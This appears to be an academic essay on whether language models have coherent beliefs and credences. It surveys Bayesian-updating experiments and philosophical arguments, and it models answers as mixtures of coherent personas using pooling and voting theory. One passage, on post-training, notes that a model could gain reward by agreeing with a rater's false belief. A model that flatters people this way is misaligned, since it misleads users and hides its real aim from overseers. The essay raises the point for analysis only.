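Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 flips of a biased coin and had it make up more. Made-up flips carry no information about the coin, so on average they should leave the model's forecast unchanged. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and every Bayesian predictor has it when the order of the data doesn't matter. Most of the models satisfied it over 25 made-up flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 flips, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not Bayesian.

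Later researchers have asked how much the failures matter. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that reordering coin flips changes a language model's forecast, which would not happen if the model were exactly Bayesian. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, mixing each model's forecasts with an even guess given 1% weight. After 256 flips, the log loss was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits above that of the ideal forecast. For comparison, an even guess on a fair coin has a log loss of 1 bit. In Agarwal (2025), *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, small transformers trained on artificial tasks came within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact answer.

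In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The researchers suggest that the earlier answers eventually give the model a summary of its own uncertainty.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models on everyday language. In one example, a speaker mentions a preference for "social observers", which should make the model more confident that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They used the probabilities the model gave to that remark after each author's name to calculate how large the shift should be. Larger models followed Bayes' theorem more closely, but every model shifted its probabilities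 too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about three on average. Even a perfect score on this example would show only that a model is good at predicting what a speaker will say, not that it has opinions about novelists.

These results also concern how a trained model responds to text, not how it learned. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that they do not show that training is conditionalization over the network's weights, or that every prompt triggers Bayesian inference.

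Newer models do much better on problems about an explicitly described world when they can reason in writing first. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein, told models exactly how likely each class was to produce each test result, and asked for updated probabilities after up to six tests. Models that had to answer immediately gave the correct class a final probability over 30 percentage points lower than did an ideal Bayesian who also chose which tests to run. With reasoning turned on, the newer models came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance.

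The reasoning models wrote out Bayes' theorem and did the arithmetic, and their written conclusions about proteins conform to conditionalization. The token predictions that produced those conclusions need only be good predictions of how a competent reasoner would continue the text.

### Why a base model might have no beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a system can be excellent at forecasting text without believing anything. They start from the premise that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, you have made a mistake, even if the belief makes you a more confident cook. Imagining that you are the head chef is not a mistake just because it is false.

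Hofweber and colleagues' next premise is that a base model's internal states have a different standard, which is whether they help give the right probabilities to the next token. Training shapes the states to do this, and a state that does it is working properly whether or not it is true. The model may well represent the world, since that helps with prediction. But if a false, simpler picture of the world predicted the training text better, having that picture would not be a defect in the model. They conclude that a base model's states are generally not beliefs, so norms for beliefs do not apply to them.

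They think it would be strange to demand coherence of a base model anyway, because it learns from text that contains many contradictions, whereas people learn from a world that contains none.

The final premise is that further training can give a model's states a new purpose. If human raters reward truthful answers, training favours states that help produce them, and truth can become part of those states' purpose. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to its surroundings through a camera could have the same effect, as could training it on text that developers selected because it was true. Training it on text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. Once a model has beliefs, the norm of consistency applies to them, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true.

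The premise about base models can be challenged. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for surviving and having children, but we don't usually call a belief correct because it leads to more children. If selection for survival and reproduction can produce states that are correct only if true, perhaps training on next tokens can too. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that perception has the function of showing us how things are, and that a base model has nothing similar. Training it to predict text favours states that match the facts in a reliable textbook, but also states that match the mistakes on a flat-earth forum.

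*Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (Stoljar and Zhang, 2024) argues that ChatGPT is not a thinker, because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) rejects that argument and proposes that if language models think at all, they probably do so arationally, purely by association. On either view, a base model that says "yes" in one sample and "no" in another has not broken a norm of rationality.

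### Getting a credence from "yes" and "no"

Probabilism can apply to a model only if the model has credences. Hofweber and colleagues calculate its credence in $p$ from its replies to the question whether $p$ is the case:

$$cr(p) = \frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent}) + P(\text{dissent})}.$$

They get the credence in not-$p$ by asking separately whether not-$p$ is the case. If they had defined it as $1 - cr(p)$, no model could have failed the test. They acknowledge that the formula captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would not work for a model that could lie.

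Suppose a base model simulates authors who always answer honestly, and 60% of them are sure of $p$ while 40% are sure of not-$p$. The formula gives the model a credence of 0.6 in $p$ and 0.4 in not-$p$. These credences are coherent, but no author holds either of them.

The formula's figure does not behave like the model's own credence, though it could still be one. Suppose $p$ is a claim about the age of the universe, and authors who deny it are four times as likely to use British spelling. If the author of the text so far has written "colour", the odds that this author accepts $p$ fall from 6:4 to 6:16, and the formula's figure falls from 0.6 to 0.27. This change is correct as a forecast of what the author will say, but a believer who became less confident about the age of the universe because of a spelling would be irrational.

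This is less of a problem for a post-trained model that nearly always answers as the Assistant. But such a model may express uncertainty in words, which the formula doesn't capture. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for Beyoncé's latest album. The model could put 80% of its probability on naming *Cowboy Carter*, or always name *Cowboy Carter* and add that it is 80% sure. With yes-or-no questions, the formula would assign a credence of 1 to a model that always replied "Yes, I'm 80% sure".

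Hofweber and colleagues leave remarks about confidence out of the formula so that they can check whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence. The model that always says it is 80% sure would fail this check, though it may be reporting its uncertainty accurately. Hase and colleagues think it is unclear which of the two ways of expressing uncertainty reflects what a post-trained model believes.

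Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that even coherent token probabilities lead to incoherent answers. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". If a program always picks the most likely reply, the model denies A, denies B and affirms that one of them is true. If the program instead samples replies in three separate conversations, one for each question, the model gives this combination of answers about 29% of the time. A person with the same credences who had to answer "yes" or "no" might give the same three answers, so the example does not show that language models are less rational than people.

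Goldstein's more distinctive point is that a model asked for a probability predicts which statement of probability is most likely to come next, which is a different task from estimating how likely the event is. If the forecasters in its training text prefer round numbers, for example, "70%" may be the best prediction of the text even when the evidence supports 73%. He also denies that token probabilities can be beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to guide action, whereas token probabilities determine the output directly.

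This objection is weaker if post-training has made the probabilities of different replies depend on what the model represents as true. The beliefs might then lie in the representations that shape the token probabilities. Goldstein doubts that this helps, because he thinks these representations also produce outputs without desires playing any role.

### Accuracy about the world and accuracy about text

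Hofweber and colleagues defend probabilism for truth-trained models with a 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce. The argument relies on the Brier score, where lower is better, rather than on bets.

A believer with credence 0.7 in $p$ and 0.6 in not-$p$ has a total squared error of $(1 - 0.7)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.45$ if $p$ is true and 0.65 if $p$ is false. Lowering both credences by 0.15 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. This reduces the errors to 0.405 and 0.605, so the believer is closer to the truth either way. Joyce proved that credences can always be improved in this way if they break the axioms of probability. Since credences that obey the axioms cannot be, anyone who wants accurate credences has a reason to keep them coherent.

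Forecasters of text do not have that reason. Suppose that people in the training text answer "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether $p$ is the case and 60% of the time when asked whether not-$p$ is the case, perhaps because they tend to agree with whatever they are asked. The table compares the two pairs of figures, first as credences about the world and then as forecasts of "yes" answers.

| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
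|---|---|---|
| As credences, if $p$ is true | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| As credences, if $p$ is false | 0.65 | 0.605 |
| As forecasts of the answers, on average | 0.45 | 0.495 |

The change improves accuracy about the world by 0.045 and reduces accuracy about the text by the same amount. It would also increase log loss, the measure used in pre-training.

Hofweber and colleagues recognise this conflict. If a chatbot trained on incoherent text and then trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may be reproducing what it learned from its data. To tell these explanations apart, they suggest training a model on text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that in early work of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and they take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a pure predictor of text would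 do the same. A model that became more coherent than its data after training for truthfulness would be better evidence.

The experiment by Hase and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. They trained a model from scratch on simple statements about people and places, changed single facts in it, and compared the resulting probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian. For instance, learning that a person studied at a school of architecture should raise the probability that they are an architect. The model's probabilities for related facts mostly failed to change as they should.

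Hase and colleagues say that failures like this could come from the editing method, from the model's inability to keep beliefs consistent, or from a tendency to keep reproducing its training text. They add that if a model simulates many authors, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

Accuracy about the world and accuracy about what people will say conflict only when a single number has to represent both. A pollster can have one estimate of what respondents will say about the Solar System and another of how it works. A language model could likewise represent a fact separately from its prediction of what a speaker will say about it. Coherence norms could then apply to its representation of the fact without making the prediction less accurate.

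### Whose aim truth would be

All of this assumes that post-training makes truth one of the model's aims. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If a rater wrongly thinks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model gets more reward by agreeing. On most questions, aiming for truth and aiming for approval lead to the same reward, so high rewards don't show which aim a model has acquired. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a similar worry arises for people, since perception may connect us only to how things appear.

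Aiming for approval would also produce a narrower kind of coherence. A rater can penalise a contradiction within one conversation, but when two raters read different conversations, neither sees that the answers conflict. Rewarding truth would still discourage conflicting answers to a factual question, because at least one of them is false. But when the raters disagree on a question, such as whether a parent may read a teenager's diary, each may reward the answer they prefer.

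There is limited evidence on whether post-training makes models more coherent. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), instruction-tuned Mistral models were about as accurate and logically coherent as the base versions. The result covers only old models and one set of questions, and training a model to follow instructions is different from training it to be truthful. A norm can also apply to a model that violates it.

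Even if post-training rewards truth, the aim might belong to the Assistant and not to the model. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines a character. The model may then learn that the Assistant tells the truth, much as a novelist might decide that a character never lies. If a user asks for a speech by a flat-earther, a model that writes a convincing one is working properly, even though the speech is false. Goldstein draws a related distinction between an agent of the model and an agent of a single conversation, and thinks his results are much more damaging to the first.

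Hofweber and colleagues could answer that training changes the model's weights, not a character. A novelist must know some chemistry to write a character who is always right about it. Likewise, a model that voices a truthful Assistant needs states that track the facts, and training will tend to correct those states whenever they lead to a false answer. When the model writes the flat-earther's speech, it can use the same states to work out what a flat-earther would deny.

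This reply is strongest if all of a model's personas draw on one shared record of the facts. Coherence norms could then apply to that record whichever persona was speaking, and a contradiction in the record would be the model's rather than a persona's. If training for truthfulness instead changes only what the model represents while it speaks as the Assistant, Hofweber and colleagues' argument supports coherence norms for the Assistant, but the model itself remains arational.

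## What a mixture of coherent personas can and cannot produce

Suppose a model has a set of personas, each perfectly coherent, and answers in each new conversation as one of them. Its answers can still contradict each other, because different personas may answer different questions. But some patterns of contradiction are impossible for such a model, however many personas it has. If a real model shows one of those patterns, a mixture of perfectly coherent personas cannot explain its contradictions.

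A model like this is a mixture of personas, each weighted by how likely the model is to answer as that persona. The weights are fixed if they stay the same whatever the user asks. Most of the relevant mathematics comes from work on expert panels, courts and consumers. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) applies some of it to personas, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses mixtures of rankings to explain models' choices. The arguments below about a mixture's credences are original and apply the older results to personas in ways that neither paper does.

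### Averages must fit together even when single answers clash

A model might have two equally weighted personas, an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist has credence 0.9 that a new bridge will open this year and 0.1 that it will not. The pessimist has credences of 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher asks in one conversation for the credence that the bridge will open, and in another for the credence that it will not. Either persona may answer in each conversation, and the four possible combinations are equally likely.

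| Who answers "will open" | Who answers "will not open" | Credences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimist | optimist | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 |
| optimist | pessimist | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.7 |
| pessimist | optimist | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.3 |
| pessimist | pessimist | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.0 |

Half of these pairs violate probabilism badly. But if the researcher repeats both questions many times, the average credences will approach 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. This has to happen, because we can regroup the averages by persona:

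$$\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.2) + \tfrac12(0.1 + 0.8) = \tfrac12(0.9 + 0.1) + \tfrac12(0.2 + 0.8) = 1.$$

Linear pooling means taking a weighted average of several people's probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone and give the example of three climate experts whose probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 average to 0.5. If the weights are the same for every event, the averages always obey the axioms of probability.

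The same regrouping works for any rule that only adds probabilities or multiplies them by constants. For example, every coherent persona's credence in "A or B" equals its credence in A plus its credence in B minus its credence in both, so the averages must satisfy the same equation. Inequalities carry over too. No coherent persona considers a flood and an earthquake together more likely than a flood, so the model's average credence in both can't exceed its average credence in a flood.

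A fixed-weight mixture of coherent personas therefore cannot explain persistent incoherence, meaning violations of these rules that remain when a researcher repeats each question and averages the answers. The researcher needs enough answers to keep the sampling error small. In the bridge example, ten conversations per question leave a standard error of about 0.16 in the sum, so an observed sum of 1.1 would be weak evidence against the mixture. With 400 conversations per question, the standard error is about 0.025, and a sum of 1.1 would be strong evidence.

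The researcher also needs to combine the personas' credences using means, because medians may not sum to 1. Suppose each of three personas gives a different candidate a 0.8 chance of winning an election and the other two candidates 0.1 each. The mean credence for each candidate is one third, but the median for each is 0.1, so the medians sum to only 0.3.

The result also assumes that only one persona answers at a time. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which one member of the group, chosen by lot, decides for everyone. They mostly study what happens when several personas shape the same answer. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the personas' scores add up, their probabilities multiply, which gives a logarithmic pool:

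$$P(o) \propto P_1(o)^{w_1} \times \cdots \times P_n(o)^{w_n}.$$

Suppose one persona gives rain 0.8, snow 0.1 and dry weather 0.1, while another gives rain 0.1, snow 0.8 and dry weather 0.1. An equally weighted logarithmic pool of the two answers a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome. For rain, it has $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.28$ for yes and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.42$ for no, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The same method gives 0.4 for snow and 0.1 for dry weather. The three credences sum to 0.9, although both personas are coherent. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of logarithmic pooling.

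A model built from coherent personas can therefore still be persistently incoherent if it blends them. But blending does little to excuse the incoherence, which comes from how the model combined the personas. Neither persona has credence 0.4 in rain, so we can't say that the three answers came from coherent speakers who disagreed.

### Averaging conditional credences

Some probability rules multiply one credence by another, and these can fail on average even with fixed weights. The law of total probability is the most important example. If $z$ is the claim that the central bank will cut interest rates and $X$ is the claim that house prices will rise, it says that

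$$P(X) = P(z)\,P(X \mid z) + P(\neg z)\,P(X \mid \neg z).$$

A language model might, for example, give equal weight to two personas, Clara and Dev. Clara expects the central bank to cut interest rates and thinks that cheap loans would push prices up. Dev doubts that the bank will cut rates, and thinks it would do so only in a slump, when prices would fall.

| Credence that … | Clara | Dev | Average |
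|---|---|---|---|
| the bank will cut rates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| prices will rise if it does | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| prices will rise if it doesn't | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| prices will rise | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Both personas obey the law, because for each of them $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. But if a researcher puts the first three averages into the formula, the result is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The model's answers therefore appear inconsistent by 0.32, and repeating the questions will not remove the gap.

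The mistake is to keep trusting Clara and Dev equally after supposing that the bank cuts rates. Clara gave a cut a probability of 0.9 and Dev gave it 0.1, so by Bayes' theorem their weights should become 0.9 and 0.1. The credence that prices will rise is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If the bank leaves rates alone, the weights reverse and the credence is again 0.82. Putting these two figures into the formula gives 0.82, as it should.

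*Combining Evidence* (2022) shows that, in general, conditionalizing a linear pool produces a weighted average of the members' updated opinions, but with new weights. Logarithmic pools don't need new weights, because updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after, a property that Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. But logarithmic pools don't preserve sums, as the weather example showed, and no pooling method has both properties unless it adopts one member's opinions.

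For two equally weighted personas, the size of the gap is

$$\tfrac14\,(z_1 - z_2)(d_1 - d_2),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their credences that the bank will cut rates, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the amounts by which a cut would raise their credences in higher prices compared with no cut. For Clara and Dev, this is $\tfrac14 \times 0.8 \times 1.6 = 0.32$. There is no gap if they agree on how likely a cut is. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) uses a condition of this kind, that updating and pooling can happen in either order when the experts agree on the probability of the evidence, to characterise linear pooling.

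We have no particular reason to expect a language model to change the weights as Bayes' theorem requires here. A user can write "suppose the bank cuts rates" to Clara as easily as to Dev, so the phrase is weak evidence of which of them will reply. The researcher can avoid the problem by asking how likely it is that the bank will cut rates and prices will rise. Clara's credence is 0.81 and Dev's is 0.01, so the average is 0.41. The average for no cut and rising prices is also 0.41, and the two add up to 0.82. A mixture with fixed weights could therefore explain a model that fails only the version with "if", but not one that fails the version with "and".

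### The most likely answer works like a majority vote

Averages are useful only if the researcher lets the model's answers vary. At a temperature near zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time, which amounts to a vote among its personas. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) shows how such a vote can go wrong. In its example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

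| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but majority votes affirm both conditions for liability and deny that the defendant is liable. If the judges are equally weighted personas and a researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation at a temperature near zero, the model will give these inconsistent answers every time.

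At temperature 1, the model says yes to the three questions in 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of conversations. These figures are coherent, because two events with probability 2/3 must occur together at least 1/3 of the time ($2/3 + 2/3 - 1 = 1/3$). At temperature 0.5, the figures become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which are incoherent because the last should be at least 0.6. Lowering the temperature can therefore create persistent incoherence that the personas don't have.

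List and Pettit prove that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can accept every possible set of consistent judges, treat all judges alike, treat all propositions alike, and always deliver a complete and consistent set of verdicts that includes everything it implies. But majority voting does give consistent verdicts if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on each question, all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes are at the other, because the majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle. Personas that differ only in how strict they are, for example, would not produce the dilemma.

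A mixture of consistent personas gives jointly consistent answers when each answer has a large enough majority. Suppose a model gives each of three answers in more than two thirds of conversations. For each answer, the personas that reject it then have less than a third of the weight, so at least one persona must accept all three. Since that persona is consistent, so are the answers. For $k$ answers, the threshold is $(k-1)/k$.

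In Huang's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always said "no" both to approving of an action and to opposing it. If the two answers express contradictory beliefs, no consistent persona would give both, so no fixed-weight mixture of such personas could give each answer more than half the time. Changing the temperature doesn't affect this limit, because it never changes whether "yes" or "no" is more likely.

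Preferences can become incoherent in the same way. Suppose three equally weighted personas rank Lisbon, Madrid and Naples as holiday destinations. One ranks them in that order, another prefers Madrid, then Naples, then Lisbon, and the third prefers Naples, then Lisbon, then Madrid. Two thirds of the weight favours Lisbon over Madrid, two thirds favours Madrid over Naples, and two thirds favours Naples over Lisbon. The model's most likely choices between pairs of cities therefore form a cycle, although no persona's preferences do. Condorcet described this paradox of voting in the 18th century, and List (2012) explains that the discursive dilemma generalises it.

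There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Write $P(x,y)$ for the share of conversations in which the model chooses $x$ over $y$. Then

$$1 \le P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) \le 2.$$

Any ranking of three options makes either one or two of the statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x" true, so the average across a mixture of rankings must lie between 1 and 2. The holiday personas average exactly 2. A model that chose Lisbon over Madrid, Madrid over Naples and Naples over Lisbon, each 90% of the time, would score 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which no fixed-weight mixture of rankings can produce.

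This condition is called the triangle inequality. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* reports that with up to five options, choice frequencies fit some mixture of rankings if and only if they satisfy the inequality for every set of three options. With more than five options, they must also meet further conditions. Economists call such a mixture a random utility model, and *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that the two are equivalent. Chawla and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a single ranking with random noise, so their rejection of random utility models does not extend to mixtures.

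A model's choices can fit a mixture of coherent personas without fitting a single ranking with occasional errors, and the reverse is also possible. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case. If a model chooses x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% of the time and x over z only 40% of the time, its choices fit a mixture, but there is no single ranking that it follows at least half the time on every pair. If the figures are 100%, 100% and 50%, the choices fit the ranking x, y, z but no mixture, because every persona would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. When the paper tested five models on moral choices, only 13 of 60 sets of choices fitted a mixture.

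Passing the test can mean little, because frequencies close to one half always satisfy the inequality (three of them add up to about 1.5). Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that raising the temperature made models more likely to pass, which they attribute to choices being closer to coin tosses.

Averaging over different questions can also hide failures. Suppose the three frequencies in the inequality are 1, 1 and 0.5 for one set of questions, and 0, 0 and 0.5 for another. Their sums are 2.5 and 0.5, so both sets fail, but the averages are all 0.5 and pass. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over twelve sets of questions, four of the five models passed, including one that had failed on every set. Researchers should therefore test each wording separately before averaging.

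### When the wording changes the persona

All these limits depend on the personas' weights staying fixed across questions. Suppose asking whether the bridge will open always brings out the optimist, and asking whether it will not open always brings out the pessimist. The credences will then be 0.9 and 0.8 in every pair of conversations, and the averages will sum to 1.7.

Dietrich and List note that one might want to give each expert more weight on questions in their own field. A model might similarly speak as a doctor about symptoms and as a lawyer about contracts. But Dietrich and List warn that if the weights vary in this way, the combined probabilities may violate the axioms of probability.

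If the weights can vary freely from question to question, two personas are enough to fit any pair of average credences. For example, one persona could be certain that the bridge will open and the other certain that it will not. Giving the first persona a weight of 0.7 when the question is "will open" produces an average credence of 0.7, and giving the second a weight of 0.6 when the question is "will not open" produces an average of 0.6. The same method can fit any other two numbers, so the good fit is no evidence that these personas exist.

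Economists have studied the same problem in consumers. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when frog's legs are also available. No single ranking of the dishes explains these choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. This explanation is attractive because frog's legs may be a sign of a good kitchen.

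Kalai and colleagues also prove that $N - 1$ rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among $N$ options, and that when $N$ is large, almost every pattern needs that many. They conclude that an explanation means less the more rankings it uses. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, by other economists, studies models in which several selves decide together and shows that, under one further assumption, five "reasons" per "mistake" are generally enough to explain a pattern of choices.

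Kalai and colleagues accept that counting rankings is only a rough guide. If someone always takes the second-largest of eight slices of cake, explaining their choices takes three rankings, but a wish not to look greedy explains the habit better. In this case, it matters that we can say briefly when each ranking applies. A persona explanation likewise needs a simple account of which wordings bring out which persona.

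It also needs evidence that the wording changed the persona. The size of the incoherence sets a minimum for that change. If the optimist's weight is $w$ for "will open" and $v$ for "will not open", the average credences sum to $1 + 0.7(w - v)$, where 0.7 is the difference between the two personas' credences. No two personas' credences can differ by more than 1, so if the averages for a claim and its denial sum to 1.2, at least 20 percentage points of weight must have moved between personas, however many there are.

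A control question could detect such a shift. Suppose the researcher asks whether most building projects finish on time, and the optimist answers yes in 90% of conversations and the pessimist in 20%. With equal weights, the model will answer yes 55% of the time. If a new wording of the bridge question raises the optimist's weight to 0.8, that should rise to 76%. The researcher could put both questions in one message and have the model answer the control question first, so that its answer about the bridge can't influence its control answer. If the control answers don't change, the new wording probably affected the answer about the bridge in some other way.

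Wasson and colleagues found that, in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of two options changed either a model's moral ranking or the way its choices failed to form one. A bias towards one position seems a simpler explanation than a switch between personas, since it is hard to see why listing an option second would bring out a different persona.

Chawla and colleagues have better evidence for mixtures. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, lives in traffic dilemmas, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and often better. A mixture that had only memorised the data would have predicted these new comparisons badly.

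But a mixture can predict well even if its rankings reflect a model's confusion rather than personas. On city populations, the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, which is actually 19th, third in two rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion, not a difference in values, and acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

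### Predictions that separate a mixture from one incoherent reasoner

The table compares a fixed-weight mixture, which speaks as one coherent persona in each conversation, with a single reasoner whose own credences and preferences are incoherent. Unless otherwise noted, each question is asked in a new conversation at temperature 1.

| What the researcher measures | Mixture of coherent personas | One incoherent reasoner |
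|---|---|---|
| Average credences in a claim and its denial | Sum to 1 | Can keep summing to something else |
| Average credences in "z and X" and "not-z and X" | Sum to the average credence in X | Can keep summing to something else |
| Two answers that contradict each other | Can't both occur more than half the time | Can both occur nearly always |
| Choice frequencies round a cycle of three options | Sum to between 1 and 2 | Can sum to anything from 0 to 3 |
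| Answers to several questions in one conversation | Vary together, as the persona changes | Need not vary together |
| Conflict within a conversation | Much lower than between conversations | Similar, unless the model copies its earlier answers |

The last row is the most useful because the researcher doesn't need to know what the personas are. The three judges show why a mixture should become more consistent as a conversation continues. If the model says there was a valid contract, it can no longer be speaking as Judge 2. If it then says there was a breach, only Judge 3 is left, and Judge 3 holds the defendant liable. This works even if the model didn't settle on a judge at the start, as long as each answer narrows down which judge it could be.

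Song and colleagues tested something close to this prediction. They had twelve models choose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, with or without a record of their last ten choices. If the models were mixtures of coherent personas, the record should rule out rankings that conflict with it and make the remaining choices more orderly. But with the record, the average number of cases that fitted a single ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The models often failed to repeat a choice even when the same pair had appeared immediately before in reverse order.

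A ten-choice record omits earlier choices, so some inconsistency could return, but that doesn't explain why the models did worse than with no record. These results are evidence against coherent personas in the twelve models tested, at least for gambles. All had at most 27 billion parameters, and several were base models, so larger post-trained models may behave differently.

If a model becomes more consistent within a conversation, it may only be matching its earlier answers, so a better test would hide its earlier answers about the bridge. The researcher could start with unrelated questions whose answers help to identify the persona, then make two copies of the conversation and ask in one whether the bridge will open and in the other whether it will not. If the opening questions make it 95% likely that the optimist is speaking, different personas will answer in only $2 \times 0.95 \times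 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of pairs, compared with 50% for fresh conversations. A reasoner that was only copying its earlier answers would be no more consistent between the two copies than between fresh conversations, because neither copy contains the other's answer.

Any shared text might make two copies more alike, so the researcher should compare them with copies whose opening exchanges are just as long but don't help identify the persona. Even a clear success wouldn't settle how many believers there are, since psychologists use the same mixtures to describe individual people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the triangle inequality to patients' repeated choices between the same items, and treats each patient as one person whose ranking changes from moment to moment.

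## What tests of probability judgments show

If a model were a fixed-weight mixture of coherent personas, its average credences would obey every rule that only adds and subtracts probabilities. A 2024 study allows a rough check of this, although it was designed to compare language models with people.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of future events. Half the pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England, such as rain and cold, and the rest concerned politics, technology and society. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They asked at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1, and required the models to reply with only a number.

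They combined the answers into eight sums that should equal zero. Two of them were

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

and

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ but not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The first expression has two positive and two negative terms, and the second has one more positive term than negative. In all four models, the average deviation from zero grew with the surplus of positive terms. People show the same pattern, and their deviations are about twice as large when the surplus is two as when it is one. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, but no model was fully coherent.

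At temperature 1, this result is evidence against a fixed-weight mixture of coherent personas. Pooling 24 pairs of events can hide violations in opposite directions, but it can't create a violation. Five answers per question are few for any one pair, but so many pairs are unlikely to deviate in the same direction by chance. A mixture whose weights changed with the question could still explain the result, but only if more cautious personas gained weight when a question contained "or", and it is hard to see why they would.

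The temperature-0 answers are weaker evidence because they are the most common answers, not averages. Suppose a model has three equally weighted personas.

| | Rain | Cold but no rain | Rain or cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Persona 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Persona 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Most common answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Each persona's first two numbers add up to its third, and the averages do too, apart from rounding. For the most common answers, the sum is off by 0.2. Other personas could just as easily make it off in the opposite direction, so a mixture of personas gives no reason to expect deviations that grow with the number of extra positive terms.

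### A coherent reasoner that reports incoherent numbers

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory that Zhu and other psychologists had proposed for human judgments. The theory describes a reasoner whose underlying probabilities are coherent but who cannot read them off directly. To judge an event with underlying probability $\theta$, the reasoner imagines $N$ cases and counts how often the event happens. A small sample is unreliable, so the reasoner moderates the count with a prior, as if it had already seen $b$ cases in which the event happened and $b$ in which it did not. The average judgment is then

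$$\frac{N}{N+2b}\,\theta + \frac{b}{N+2b}.$$

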